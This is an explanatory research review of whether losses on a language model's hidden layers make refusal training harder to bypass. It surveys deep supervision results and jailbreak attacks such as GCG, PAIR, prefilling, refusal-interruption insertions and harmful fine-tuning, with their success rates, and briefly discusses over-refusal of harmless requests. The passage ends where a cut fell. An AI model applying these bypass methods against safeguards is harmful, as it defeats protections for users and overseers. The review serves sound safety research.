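# Can supervising a language model's intermediate layers make its safety behavior harder to bypass?

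## What does it mean to supervise a model's middle layers, and what is deep safety?

Intermediate supervision trains a neural network using losses computed from its hidden layers as well as the usual loss on its output. Researchers developed it for image classifiers and later used it to make language models faster. Developers now train language models to refuse harmful requests mostly by scoring the final text, and attackers can often bypass the resulting refusals. Adding losses at intermediate layers might give a model a more robust internal signal of harm, or it might only teach the model a superficial refusal cue at each layer. Few experiments test this directly, so much of the argument relies on related results.

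### Hidden states, losses and gradients

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. Nearly all current models are transformers, which consist of a stack of similar layers. The model first turns each token into a list of numbers, and each layer passes an updated list to the next. This list is the token's hidden state. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, it has 4,096 entries. Elhoushi, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024), in *LayerSkip*, write the update as

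$$x_{l+1} = x_l + f_l(x_l)$$

where $x_l$ is the hidden state that enters layer $l$ and $f_l$ is what the layer computes, partly from the states of earlier tokens. A layer therefore adds to the state it receives and does not replace it. After the last layer, an output head turns the final state into a probability for every token in the vocabulary.

All the hidden states have the same length, so the output head can also read the earlier ones, though less reliably. Elhoushi and colleagues applied the output head after every layer of a 32-layer Llama model that was completing a piece of code. On average, the model needed 23.45 layers to reach its final prediction for a token. At one position, the right word was already the top prediction at layer 7, but another word replaced it between layers 22 and 26 before it returned to the top.

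A loss measures how far a model's output is from the desired one. For next-token prediction, it is usually the cross-entropy, $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the correct token. This loss is about 0.7 when $p$ is 0.5 and 4.6 when $p$ is 0.01. Backpropagation computes the gradient, which is how much the loss would change with a small change in each weight, and the optimizer moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Because backpropagation runs from the last layer to the first, a loss on the output also changes the middle layers, but only through the layers above them. It doesn't constrain what those middle layers represent as long as the output is right.

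### Refusal training and how attackers bypass it

A model fresh from pre-training will continue almost any text, harmful or not. Developers then use a mix of three methods to make it safer. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate written refusals. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a reward model trained on people's preferences scores the model's own responses. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs of responses instead of a reward model, and raises the probability of the safe response relative to the unsafe one. In their standard form, all three methods evaluate only the response. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) argues that such training only makes existing refusal patterns more likely and leaves the ability to produce harmful content in place, although it infers this from studies of reasoning rather than by measuring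 safety training.

A jailbreak is any manipulation that gets a safety-trained model to answer a harmful request. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer under a given attack, so lower is safer. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, measured it on HEx-PHI, a set of 330 harmful instructions, with GPT-4 as the judge. The attacks that recur in this literature are:

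- GCG, which uses the model's gradients to search for a string of tokens to append to the request;
- PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request in the light of the target's replies;
- TAP, which does the same along a branching tree of rewrites;
- AutoDAN, which searches for jailbreak prompts that read like natural text;
- prefilling, which fixes the first words of the response and lets the model continue from there;
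- decoding attacks, which sample many responses under different randomness settings;
- fine-tuning attacks, which train the model further on a few harmful examples.

A defense can do well against all of these and still fail against an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of that defense. *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn, 2024) points out that assessments of new defenses have repeatedly been too optimistic, from early computer vision to language models. One common cause is gradient masking, where the defense hinders the attacker's search but successful attacks still exist.

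### Adding losses at the layers in between

With intermediate supervision the training objective becomes

$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{output}} + \sum_{l} \alpha_l L_l$$

where $L_l$ is a loss computed from the hidden state at layer $l$ and $\alpha_l$ is the weight that the designer gives it. When the same task loss sits at several depths, the usual name is deep supervision. Lee, Xie and colleagues (2014), in *Deeply-Supervised Nets*, introduced the scheme with a small classifier on each hidden layer of an image network. The loss at layer $l$ depends only on the weights up to that layer, so its gradient reaches them without passing through the rest of the stack. Lee and colleagues also set a threshold: once a hidden layer's loss falls below it, the term vanishes and training attends to the output alone.

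It matters which layers are supervised and how much weight each layer's loss gets. Designers can supervise every hidden layer or only a few. *Deeply-supervised Knowledge Synergy* (2019) reports that GoogLeNet was supervised at two. Lee and colleagues considered whether learning useful features in the middle layers might make the final answer worse, and saw no sign of this in their image experiments. But Elhoushi and colleagues found that applying losses at all layers of a language model on every training step slowed training and made the last layer less accurate. They therefore switched on the layers' losses in rotation or one after another, and gave later layers more weight.

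$L_l$ also varies in what it measures, and three kinds are in use. In the simplest, a small classifier predicts a label from the hidden state, such as whether the request is harmful. This closely resembles a probe, which researchers train to read a property from hidden states without changing the model. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced the linear version and found that classes became easier to separate with every layer, even though the network's only loss was at the output. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) trained a small network to classify prompts as harmful or harmless from Llama-3.1-8B's stored hidden state at each prompt's last token. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes linear probes that watch for harmful content while a response is still streaming. In all these cases the gradient stops at the probe, whereas under intermediate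 supervision it continues into the model and changes the hidden states that the classifier reads.

A loss can instead score an answer decoded at an exit, a point in the stack of layers where an output head turns the hidden state into tokens. Elhoushi and colleagues use one shared head for every layer. In safety training, the target answer would be a refusal or some other safe response, so this loss trains a layer to produce hidden states that decode into particular words, while a label loss trains it to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones.

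The remaining option is to set a target for the hidden state itself, with no label and no text. Li and Harris (2026), in *SafeDepth*, give a plain example in work on models that skip layers to save computation. They train a small adapter to stand in for a skipped layer, with the loss

$$\left\| \tilde h - h \right\|^2 + \lambda\left[1 - \cos(\tilde h, h)\right]$$

where $h$ is the state that the full layer would have produced and $\tilde h$ is the adapter's. The first term matches the two vectors and the second matches their directions. A safety loss can turn this round and move the states of harmful content away from where they were, which is the approach of *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024).

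### Three meanings of "deep"

Writers on safety use "deep" for at least three properties, and evidence for one of them is not evidence for the others.

Layer depth is how far through a model's sequence of layers a computation happens. Li and Harris show that it matters for safety. On WildJailbreak, a set of adversarial prompts, a Llama model gave harmful responses 8.33% of the time, while two versions of it that skip layers did so 41.67% and 31.25% of the time. Running more layers did not reliably reduce harmful responses, since restoring a single skipped layer lowered the rate in some places and raised it in others. Harmful intent was already detectable in the earlier layers, but running or skipping one later layer could still determine whether the response was safe.

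Token depth is how far into the response a safety effect reaches. A model has little token depth if it normally refuses from the first word but complies when that word is replaced.

The third property is whether the behavior depends on a harm representation, which is an internal signal that tracks whether a request or response is harmful and that later layers use. The last condition matters because a probe can find a signal that does not affect the model's decision. *HARC* (2026) reports that safety-trained models encode harmfulness and refusal as separable directions in hidden-state space, and that jailbreaks work by suppressing one or the other. The strength of the refusal direction controls whether the model refuses.

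A training method can have one of these properties without the others. For example, a loss at layer 10 that rewards "I cannot" as the opening words acts deep in the network but only on the start of the response, and it may not involve any representation of harm. Training a model to refuse a hundred tokens into an answer acts deep in the response but doesn't require a loss at any middle layer.

### How far refusal training reaches into a response

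Most of the evidence called deep safety concerns token depth, and most of that goes back to Qi and colleagues. Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" on 96.1% of the HEx-PHI instructions. Qi and colleagues then forced the base model, which has had no safety training, to begin its answers the same way. Its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 16.4% with "I cannot", and to 2.1% with "I apologize, but I cannot". A base model already tends to continue a refusal as a refusal, so safety training can get most of its effect by changing only the opening words. That is a shortcut, meaning a cue that satisfies the training loss on the training data but does not match the intended property elsewhere.

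To see whether real chat models do this, the researchers compared each one with its base model at every token position in a set of harmful answers. They measured the difference with KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions agree and grows as they differ. It was high over the first few tokens and much lower afterwards. Suppose, as an extreme case, that a model gives the first token of a harmful answer probability zero but would complete the answer with certainty once that token is there. The model would never produce the answer on its own, but it would if an attacker supplied the first token. Prefilling attacks supply the opening tokens in this way, and against Llama-2-7B-Chat they succeeded 42.1% of the time with 5 harmful tokens and 57.0% with 40. Fine-tuning attacks also changed the model most at the first tokens, and six gradient steps on harmful examples raised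 the attack success rate from 1.5% to 87.9%. In an experiment where ordinary fine-tuning on such examples brought the rate to 88.9%, adding a penalty on changes at the early tokens, strongest over the first five, kept it at 4.6%.

As a remedy, Qi and colleagues trained on "safety recovery examples", which contain up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer followed by a refusal. Ordinary training does not cover this case because people rarely write such text and a model that has learned to refuse rarely produces it. Training on examples made from 256 harmful instructions reduced the success rate of 40-token prefilling attacks from 57.0% to 4.5%. The success rate of GCG attacks on HEx-PHI fell less, from 36.5% to 18.4%, and the model remained vulnerable to fine-tuning on harmful data. All the losses in these experiments were computed on output tokens.

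*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) attributes the shallowness of ordinary training to autoregressive consistency, a model's tendency to continue a response in the direction it has already taken. Suppose that after a few tokens of refusal the base model gives each further refusal token a probability above $1-\epsilon$. The output probabilities then barely respond to changes in the scores behind them (the squared norm of the matrix of derivatives is below $2\epsilon$), so late tokens contribute a gradient of order $\sqrt{\epsilon}$. Nearly all of the update comes from the early tokens, and the late positions stay close to the base model, so the next training step starts from much the same situation. The proof assumes a small $\epsilon$, but in the two Llama models the paper measures, the probability of the next token rose only to around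 0.5 after the opening positions. At $\epsilon = 0.5$ the bound is 1, which every distribution satisfies, so the argument supports the direction of the effect better than its size.

It also predicts a new attack, in which Lyu and colleagues cut off a refusal at a random point, added a short harmful passage and let the model continue. This succeeded more than 75% of the time on Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-2-9b-it, even after a long stretch of refusal. Training on recovery examples in the style of Qi and colleagues helped only partly. With 50-token passages, prefilling attacks succeeded 9.0% of the time on the Llama model trained this way, and random insertions succeeded 22.3% of the time. When the model was trained on the worst of 32 insertion points instead, the rates were 11.0% for prefilling and 3.4% for random insertion. Each kind of training worked best against the attack it resembled,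 although insertion training also cut GCG's success rate from 34.5% to 2.5%.

*Safety Alignment Depth in Large Language Models* (2025), an earlier theoretical paper, treats the response as a Markov chain, a process whose next step depends only on its present state. It makes refusal an absorbing state, which the model never leaves once it enters. But random insertion edits the response from outside, which takes the model out of that state.

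Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) tested much longer prefills in *Any-Depth Alignment*, up to thousands of tokens. On one benchmark, 25 harmful tokens cut refusal rates from nearly 100% to below 10%, and Claude Sonnet 4, a stronger model from Anthropic, fell below 25% at 100 tokens. With 500 tokens, Gemma-2-9b-it refused at most 1.3% of the time, and a version trained on recovery examples refused between 47% and 61.3% of the time, depending on the benchmark. Yet the hidden states still carried information about harm. Zhang and colleagues inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn into the middle of the response and trained a linear probe on the hidden state there. The probe caught at least 99.7% of the same 500-token cases and flagged only 0.4% of XSTest, a set of safe prompts with alarming keywords. The refusal and detection rates are not quite comparable, because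 the models had to produce a refusal within 50 tokens, while the probe only had to raise a flag.

Other methods have also extended token depth without applying losses at the middle layers. Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, kept the standard DPO loss, but ordered the training pairs from easy to hard and updated the reference model between stages. The drop in log-probability of unsafe tokens at positions 20 to 100 grew from 3.3 to 9.0. *SAVeR²* (2026) trains the model to reason about safety and reports a divergence from the base model that stays high throughout the response. In *ShallowDefend* (2026), the change shifts to an assessment that the model writes before it commits to a decision. Qi and colleagues caution that KL divergence measures how much a model has changed at a position, but not whether the change was an improvement. Kumar and colleagues'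 measure avoids this problem. Early concentration also occurs in diffusion language models, which fill in a whole response over repeated denoising steps instead of writing from left to right. *Beyond Token Positions* (2026) locates their refusals in the first 8% of the steps.

The evidence comes from selected models and settings, so it does not show that safety training is always superficial. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) notes that finding some refusal behavior in a few components does not mean that safety as a whole is a filter added to the model.

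### Two hypotheses about intermediate losses

Zhang and colleagues used a probe to detect a signal of harm in the hidden states of models that went on to write harmful text. Intermediate supervision acts on those hidden states, and there are two main accounts of what it would do to them.

One view is that losses at several depths strengthen the signal and lead later layers to use it, which gives the model a robust representation of harm. This is because the gradient reaches each layer directly, and an attacker would have to disturb the signal at many layers at once. Another view is that each layer learns whatever feature most easily lowers its own loss, such as the vocabulary of the harmful training prompts or a tendency to begin with "I cannot". Supervising more layers does not automatically help, because the losses usually share the same examples and labels. A surface cue that satisfies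 one loss can satisfy them all, and an attack that removes the cue would then defeat every layer together.

Testing on new attacks should help distinguish a harm representation from a shortcut. A harm representation should still work when the wording or attack method is unlike anything in training, and it should substantially resist adaptive attacks, whereas a shortcut should work well only against familiar attacks. Gradient masking makes the results harder to interpret, because a low success rate for GCG may only mean that its search failed.

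The opposite error is over-refusal, where a model refuses harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. One test is a question about how to kill a frozen computer program, because the question shares only a verb with a request for violence. A model can answer it if it represents harm, but will refuse if it relies on the verb. If the shortcut hypothesis is right, safety gains should therefore come with over-refusal.

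Further training is harder to interpret because the signal a probe detects can survive after its connection to refusal breaks. When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the recovery-trained Gemma model on ordinary instructions, its refusal rate under 100-token prefilling fell from 90% to 10% in 50 steps. Their probe on the same family of model still caught over 99% of such cases after 1,000 steps. We would expect a shortcut to wear off faster than a representation that later layers depend on, but testing this requires measuring both refusals and the probe. An experiment that measured only refusals would wrongly conclude that the representation was lost, and one that measured only the probe would miss the drop in refusals.

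## How does a loss at a middle layer change the features a network learns?

A loss at a middle layer makes its target easier to read from that layer's hidden states. It can also lead the layer to discard information that later layers need but the target does not. Most of the evidence comes from image networks, where the effect on the final answer ranges from no extra errors to more than three times as many. The effect depends largely on whether the output loss still trains the early layers.

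### Which weights each loss reaches

Suppose a designer adds a loss $L_l$ at layer $l$ with weight $\alpha$. Following Li, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Review on Deep Supervision*, one can write a training step for the weights $\theta_j$ of layer $j$ as

$$\theta_j \leftarrow \begin{cases} \theta_j - \eta\,\dfrac{\partial L_{\text{output}}}{\partial \theta_j} & \text{if } j > l \\[2ex] \theta_j - \eta\left(\dfrac{\partial L_{\text{output}}}{\partial \theta_j} + \alpha\,\dfrac{\partial L_l}{\partial \theta_j}\right) & \text{if } j \le l \end{cases}$$

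where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Layers above $l$ take no part in computing $L_l$, so their weights get no gradient from it. They still change, because their inputs change and the output loss trains them on the new inputs. Wang, Lee and colleagues (2015), in *Training Deeper Convolutional Networks with Deep Supervision*, give a concrete case. They attached a side branch after the fourth convolutional layer of an image network. The branch's loss trained those four layers and the branch itself, and only the output loss trained the rest.

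A safety loss at layer 10 of a 32-layer language model can likewise make harmfulness easy to decode from that layer's activations, but only the output loss can train layers 11 to 32 to use that information.

In the layers that both losses reach, the two gradients add. If $g_{\text{out}}$ is the gradient of the output loss and $g_l$ that of the middle loss, one small step changes the output loss by approximately

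$$\Delta L_{\text{output}} \approx -\eta\left(\|g_{\text{out}}\|^2 + \alpha\, g_{\text{out}} \cdot g_l\right)$$

When the two gradients point in similar directions, their dot product is positive and the middle loss helps improve the output. When the dot product is negative, the middle loss slows that improvement, and a large enough $\alpha$ makes the output worse. The sign can change during training, so a middle loss that helps early on may do harm later.

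### Why researchers first supervised hidden layers

Researchers first added losses at middle layers to make deeper networks trainable. Backpropagation multiplies derivatives layer by layer, so the gradient can become vanishingly small by the time it reaches the first layers of a deep network. *Going Deeper with Convolutions* (2014) introduced GoogLeNet, a 22-layer image classifier with small classifiers attached to two of its middle stages. Both predicted the same 1,000 classes as the main output, and their losses had a weight of 0.3. The designers expected these extra losses to strengthen the gradient, make the lower layers better at telling classes apart, and reduce overfitting. They discarded the small classifiers after training.

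Lee and colleagues supervised every hidden layer instead. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, this lowered test error from 0.50% to 0.39% with one type of classifier and from 0.56% to 0.51% with another. Wang, Lee and colleagues trained the network for 10 to 50 steps, found the layer where the average gradient fell below $10^{-7}$, and put the branch there. They reduced the weight of the added loss to zero during training, so the network finished on the output loss alone. Their eight-layer network had an error of 33.8% on ImageNet, a large set of labeled photographs, compared with 34.7% for the same network without the branch. The comparison is imperfect because the network without the branch started from the weights of a shallower one.

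Experiments in *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (Szegedy, Vanhoucke and colleagues, 2015) count against the gradient explanation. Networks trained with and without a side classifier progressed almost identically until both were highly accurate, and the network with the side classifier reached a slightly higher plateau near the end of training. Removing the lower of GoogLeNet's two side classifiers did not harm the final result. The paper concludes that side classifiers act as regularizers, which limit overfitting, and do little to develop low-level features. In support, it reports that the main output improved when the side branch contained a standard regularizer such as dropout.

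In transformers, vanishing gradients are an even weaker reason to supervise middle layers, because each layer adds its output to its input, which gives the gradient a direct path back to earlier layers. The argument for supervising a language model's middle layers therefore has to be based on the features that the loss produces.

### When an early classifier harms the final one

Lee and colleagues gave a theoretical reason to expect no conflict between the loss at a hidden layer and the loss at the output. If the classifier at a hidden layer reaches a given loss, the later layers can reach the same loss by passing the hidden state on unchanged. But this guarantees only that the output can do as well as the hidden layer, and an output produced this way keeps any shortcut that the hidden layer relied on.

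Such conflict occurs in practice in multi-exit networks, which save computation by letting easy images leave at an early classifier and whose classifiers are all trained jointly. In *Multi-Scale Dense Networks for Resource Efficient Image Classification*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2017) attached a single early classifier at one of six evenly spaced positions and gave its loss the same weight as the final classifier's. In a ResNet on CIFAR-100, a benchmark of small images in 100 classes, this reduced the final classifier's accuracy by up to 7%, with greater damage the earlier the added classifier sat. They attribute this to the early loss favoring features that are useful right away and collapsing information that later layers would have turned into better features. *Dynamic Hierarchical Mimicking Towards Consistent Optimization Objectives* (2020) gives the same explanation for drops in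 accuracy when designers attach simple classifiers to very deep networks.

A DenseNet was affected much less. Each of its layers receives the outputs of all earlier layers, so a later layer can bypass features that the early classifier has distorted. Huang and colleagues built their own network on this principle. A ResNet's layers add their outputs to their inputs, but this did not prevent the damage. Transformer layers do the same, so the ResNet result is more relevant to language models.

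A loss at a middle layer doesn't always do damage. In *Contrastive Deep Supervision* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2022), adding ordinary classifiers to the middle of a ResNet-50 raised accuracy from 77.81% to 78.96% on CIFAR-100 and barely changed it on ImageNet, from 75.30% to 75.37%. The weight of the loss and the design of the classifier probably help determine whether the loss does damage. A side classifier with several layers can process the features before it predicts a label, while a linear classifier needs the network's own layer to make the label directly readable.

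### What isolated training removes

In all these experiments the output loss still trained the early layers. Wang, Ni and colleagues (2021) tested what happens when it doesn't in *Revisiting Locally Supervised Learning*. They divided a ResNet-32 into successive blocks, gave each block its own classifier and stopped the gradient at every boundary, so each block learned only from its own label loss. This saves memory, but it raised test error on ten-class CIFAR-10 from 7.37% with end-to-end training to 24.59% with 16 blocks.

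To find the cause, Wang and colleagues froze the trained networks and fitted a linear classifier to each layer's features. In the isolated networks, the first block's features were far more separable than those at the same depth in the end-to-end network, meaning the classifier made fewer errors telling the classes apart. Their later blocks improved separability little, while the end-to-end network kept improving with depth, most of all in its later layers, and its final features were more separable than those of the isolated networks.

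Wang and colleagues then estimated how much information the features contained. The mutual information $I(h, y)$ is the amount by which knowing the features $h$ reduces uncertainty about the label $y$, however complex the computation needed to extract the label. $I(h, x)$ is the same quantity for the input image $x$. They estimated $I(h, y)$ by training a new network to classify images from $h$, and $I(h, x)$ by training a decoder to reconstruct the image from $h$. In the end-to-end network, $I(h, y)$ stayed level through all layers while $I(h, x)$ gradually fell, so the network discarded only irrelevant detail. In the isolated networks, both quantities dropped within the first few blocks, so the features contained less information about the label even though it was easier to read from them.

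The two findings fit together because a short block can use only the evidence that a few layers can process. Evidence that needs more processing doesn't help reduce the block's own loss, so training doesn't push the block to keep it, and later layers can't recover it once it is lost. In a smaller experiment that supports this account, Wang and colleagues pasted handwritten digits onto photographs and trained networks to name the digit, the background or the digit's position. End-to-end training preserved the information about whichever label it used, while isolated training usually lost some of it. The researchers estimated this information by training extra networks to recover it from the features, so the estimates depend on how well those networks learned and are not exact.

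As a remedy, Wang and colleagues replaced the plain label loss with one that also rewards keeping information about the input:

$$L = \alpha\left[-I(h, x) + \beta\, I(h, r^*)\right]$$

Here $r^*$ is the irrelevant content that the features carry, such as the weather in a picture of a car. Nobody can compute $I(h, r^*)$ directly, but it is at most $I(h, x) - I(h, y)$. Substituting this bound gives a loss they could train on:

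$$\bar{L} = -\lambda_1 I(h, x) - \lambda_2 I(h, y), \qquad \lambda_1 = \alpha(1-\beta),\quad \lambda_2 = \alpha\beta$$

Each block gets a decoder trained to reconstruct the image and a head trained to predict the labels. The table compares the results for the ResNet-32. The middle row is for a method with the same larger head but no decoder.

| Test error on CIFAR-10 | 2 blocks | 4 blocks | 8 blocks | 16 blocks |
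|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label loss, linear head | 10.30% | 16.07% | 21.19% | 24.59% |
| Label loss, larger head | 8.69% | 11.48% | 14.17% | 16.21% |
| Information-preserving loss | 7.76% | 8.58% | 11.13% | 12.75% |

The larger head alone removed much of the added error, and preserving information removed more. With 16 blocks, the error was still well above the 7.37% of end-to-end training, but a deeper ResNet-110 split into two blocks had about the same error as its end-to-end counterpart (6.42% against 6.50%). The first block did better with a small weight on the label relative to preserving information, while a later block benefited from a larger one.

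Joint training need not lose as much as training layers in isolation, because the output loss still reaches the early layers. If an early layer discards something the final classifier needs, the output loss is higher than it could be, and its gradient pushes the layer to keep that information. But the early layers follow the sum of two gradients and learn a compromise between them, so the protection is partial, as Huang and colleagues' 7% figure shows. Designers can strengthen it by giving the middle loss a low weight, reducing that weight during training, or switching the loss off once it falls below a threshold, as Lee and colleagues did. Li and colleagues report that most designs give the added losses less weight than the output loss. They also warn, though they did not measure this, that supervising too many layers makes a network converge too quickly and generalize worse.

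### Middle-layer targets other than the task label

If early layers are badly suited to the final task, a designer can give them a different one. Contrastive deep supervision trains the middle layers to recognize that two altered versions of an image, for instance with different colors, come from the same original. A small projection head turns the features into a vector $z$, and for a matching pair $i$ and $j$ the loss is

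$$-\log \frac{\exp(z_i \cdot z_j / \tau)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp(z_i \cdot z_k / \tau)}$$

where $\tau$ is a constant and $k$ runs over the other images in the batch. The loss falls as the pair's vectors move together and away from the rest. Only the output keeps the ordinary label loss. With this change, the ResNet-50 that had gained almost nothing on ImageNet from ordinary middle classifiers rose to 78.25%, about three points above the baseline. The middle layers did not always go without labels, though. Some of Zhang and colleagues' experiments used a variant that also treats images of the same class as matching pairs, so the gain does not come purely from removing the label.

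Representation alignment (REPA) trains the middle-layer features of a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step, to match features from another network. In *Representation Alignment for Generation* (2024), a small trainable network projects the middle layer's hidden states, computed from the noisy image, and an added loss rewards their similarity to the features that a frozen, pretrained image encoder computes from the clean image. The total loss is $L_{\text{velocity}} + \lambda L_{\text{REPA}}$, where the first term is the usual denoising objective. The aim is to give the later layers useful information about the image's content, from which they can reconstruct the details.

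Follow-up work gives fairly consistent advice about where to apply the alignment loss. *iFSQ* (2026) found the best layer about a third of the way through the network, at layer 8 of 24, 12 of 36 and 16 of 48, for both diffusion models and models that generate images token by token. *U-REPA* (2025) found it nearer the middle in networks with long skip connections. *Learning to Think in Physics* (2026), which uses alignment to discourage shortcut learning in models of physical systems, also got its best results from a middle block. It attributes the weaker results of early blocks to features that are not yet abstract enough. *We Have Been Interpreting Diffusion Transformer Backbone Behaviors Wrong* (2026) reports that the best position moves toward earlier layers as training proceeds. Shifting the loss from layer 13 to layer 9 over the first 50,000 steps worked significantly better than the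 reverse schedule.

Supervising more layers did not increase the benefit. In one comparison in *RouteREPA* (2026), aligning layers 4 and 6 together gave image-quality scores between those for aligning either layer alone.

The benefit can also fade as training continues. *Pixel-Space Diffusion Transformers* (2026) explains that the pretrained encoder ignores visual variation that the generator eventually has to learn, so a loss that speeds up early training can limit later training. The HASTE method stops the alignment loss partway through for this reason, based on an analysis showing that the alignment and denoising gradients grow less compatible. *Where Should a Diffusion Transformer Meet Its Teacher?* (2026) instead keeps the loss and uses the agreement between the gradients to choose which layer to supervise. *RouteREPA* trains the network to select one representation for alignment and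 a separate one for generation, so the one used for generation doesn't have to resemble the encoder's features.

*What matters for Representation Alignment* (2025) compared many encoders and found that REPA's benefit came from the spatial structure of their features, not from global information about the image, such as what it shows. A middle-layer loss designed around a concept can therefore improve the output for a different reason than its designer had in mind, and only a test of the features themselves will reveal this.

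### Losses at several layers of a language model

Fewer experiments have studied language models. Elhoushi and colleagues found that next-token losses at all layers made the last layer less accurate, which fits the image results. *ELF-R* (2026) applies REPA to diffusion language models, aligning their hidden states for noisy text with those of an ordinary language model that reads the clean text.

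The most informative comparison comes from speculative decoding, in which a small draft model proposes several tokens and a larger model checks them in one pass. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Draft in Parallel, Condition Through Depth*, supervised each layer of a five-layer draft model in two different ways. One was cross-entropy over the full vocabulary at every layer. The other was the loss

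$$1 - \cos(e_l, C_y), \qquad e_l \propto R_l h_l$$

where $R_l$ projects the hidden state $h_l$ to a smaller number of dimensions and $C_y$ is a compressed embedding of the correct token. This loss constrains only the direction of the projection. The table gives the average number of tokens that the model advanced per round on sets of mathematics, programming and conversation tasks, where higher is better.

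| Loss at the middle layers | MATH-500 | MBPP | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.75 | 3.48 | 2.91 |
| Full-vocabulary cross-entropy | 3.67 | 3.40 | 2.84 |
| Direction of a projection | 3.85 | 3.63 | 2.99 |

Training every layer to predict the token worked worse than no intermediate supervision, while training every layer to match a direction in a small subspace worked better. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the token-prediction loss interferes with the contextual computation in later layers. The geometry is consistent with this explanation, because the gradient of the cosine loss can move a hidden state only within the dimensions that $R_l$ reads, leaving the others free for different information, while cross-entropy can push the state in any direction that the vocabulary's embeddings span. The differences are only 2 to 4% and come from a very small model, so they are weak evidence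 about how a large chat model would respond.

If the pattern carries over to safety training, a harmful/harmless label should interfere less than a refusal decoded at every layer, because with a linear head the label loss pushes each hidden state along a single direction. But the network can also easily satisfy such a narrow target with a shortcut.

### A worked example with a keyword and an intent

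The numbers in this hypothetical example are calculated, not measured. A three-layer model is trained to classify requests as harmful or harmless, with equal numbers of each. The presence or absence of a keyword such as "kill" can be read at layer 1 and matches the label for 95% of requests in each class. The request's intent always matches the label, but only layer 3 can compute it, and it needs details, such as the object of the verb, that layers 1 and 2 have to pass on.

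With no information, the best prediction is a probability of 0.5, and the loss is $\ln 2 = 0.693$ nats (a nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms). With the keyword, the best prediction is 0.95 for the class that it indicates, and the loss becomes

$$-0.95 \ln 0.95 - 0.05 \ln 0.05 = 0.049 + 0.150 = 0.199$$

A loss at layer 1 falls from 0.693 to 0.199 on the keyword alone, and it cannot fall further because intent is not available at that layer. This loss does not reward layer 1 for passing on the object of the verb. A second loss at layer 2 would also stop at 0.199, since layer 2 can copy the keyword forward. The two supervised layers would then agree on every request, including the 5% that both get wrong.

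If the layers train in isolation, layer 1 may well discard the details. Layer 3 then receives only the keyword, and the output loss also stays at 0.199. Wang, Ni and colleagues measured this information collapse. Under joint training, the output loss can still fall from 0.199 to nearly zero if layer 3 learns intent, and its gradient pushes layers 1 and 2 to preserve the information layer 3 requires.

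That reward is smaller than it was before the model learned the keyword. Let the model's score for "harmful" be $ak + bs$, where $k$ is $+1$ if the keyword is present and $-1$ if it is absent, and $s$ does the same for harmful intent. When $b$ is zero, the rate at which the loss falls as $b$ increases equals the average probability that the model assigns to the wrong answer. This is 0.5 at the start of training. Once the model uses the keyword, it is

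$$0.95 \times 0.05 + 0.05 \times 0.95 = 0.095$$

so the pressure to use intent has dropped by a factor of about five. A model trained only on its output might learn the keyword first as well, because it is the easier feature. The layer-1 loss makes this more likely by rewarding the keyword directly.

Whether the output loss makes up for this depends first on the data. Half of the remaining pressure comes from the 5% of requests where the keyword misleads. If the keyword matched the label 99% of the time, the pressure would be 0.02, and if it always matched, both losses could reach zero without the model using intent. Harmless requests that contain alarming words, and harmful ones that don't, therefore help more here than supervising more layers. The hidden states must also be able to hold both the keyword and the details, and the layer-1 loss must be weak enough, or end early enough, that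 it doesn't displace the details by making the keyword more readable.

The classifier at layer 1 still relies on the keyword even when the output recovers. This matters most for designs that take a safe answer from an early exit.

Unlike the example, real safety training starts from a pretrained model, which has probably already learned much of what it needs to recognize intent. So the greater risk is that training ties refusal to the keyword first, leaving only a weak gradient to tie it to intent.

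## Has supervising hidden layers made image classifiers robust to attack?

Researchers have tried to protect image classifiers by separating the classes in their hidden layers and by taking a vote among classifiers at many layers. Both methods scored high on robustness at first, but their scores fell sharply when other researchers ran stronger attacks. In one case, the share of images classified correctly under attack fell from a reported 32% to 0.3%. This evidence is older than the work on language models. It is also more precise, because an attack on an image has an exact size limit and every image has a correct label.

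### How far the comparison with language models goes

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels it. Most of the experiments here use the CIFAR images and let the attacker change each color value by at most 8/255 of its range. Robust accuracy is the share of images that the classifier still labels correctly under attack, so higher is safer. The standard attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeatedly takes a small step that raises the classifier's loss and then clips the image back inside the limit:

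$$x_{t+1} = \Pi_\epsilon\left(x_t + \gamma\,\operatorname{sign}\nabla_x L(x_t, y)\right)$$

Here $\gamma$ is the step size and $\Pi_\epsilon$ is the clipping. GCG is the closest counterpart for text.

In both image classifiers and language models, an added loss makes a label easier to read from hidden states on the training data, and an attacker then searches for inputs where the network fails. This similarity matters because a test that makes the defense look stronger than it is for one kind of model can do the same for the other.

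Language models differ from image classifiers in other ways. Someone attacking a language model can rewrite the whole prompt, so the defender faces a much wider range of inputs. Tokens are also discrete, and a gradient is only a rough guide to which token to swap, so a failed search for an attack is weaker evidence of robustness on text than on images. Image classifiers learn most of their features from labels, unlike pretrained language models. A hidden-layer loss that failed on images could therefore still work on a language model, but well-separated hidden states would not be enough evidence that it does.

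### Pushing classes apart at several layers

Mustafa, Khan and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Defense by Restricting the Hidden Space of Deep Neural Networks*, argued that small perturbations succeed because images of different classes lie close together in hidden space. Their remedy gives each of the $k$ classes a learned center $w_j$. For an image with features $f_i$ and class $y_i$, the added loss is

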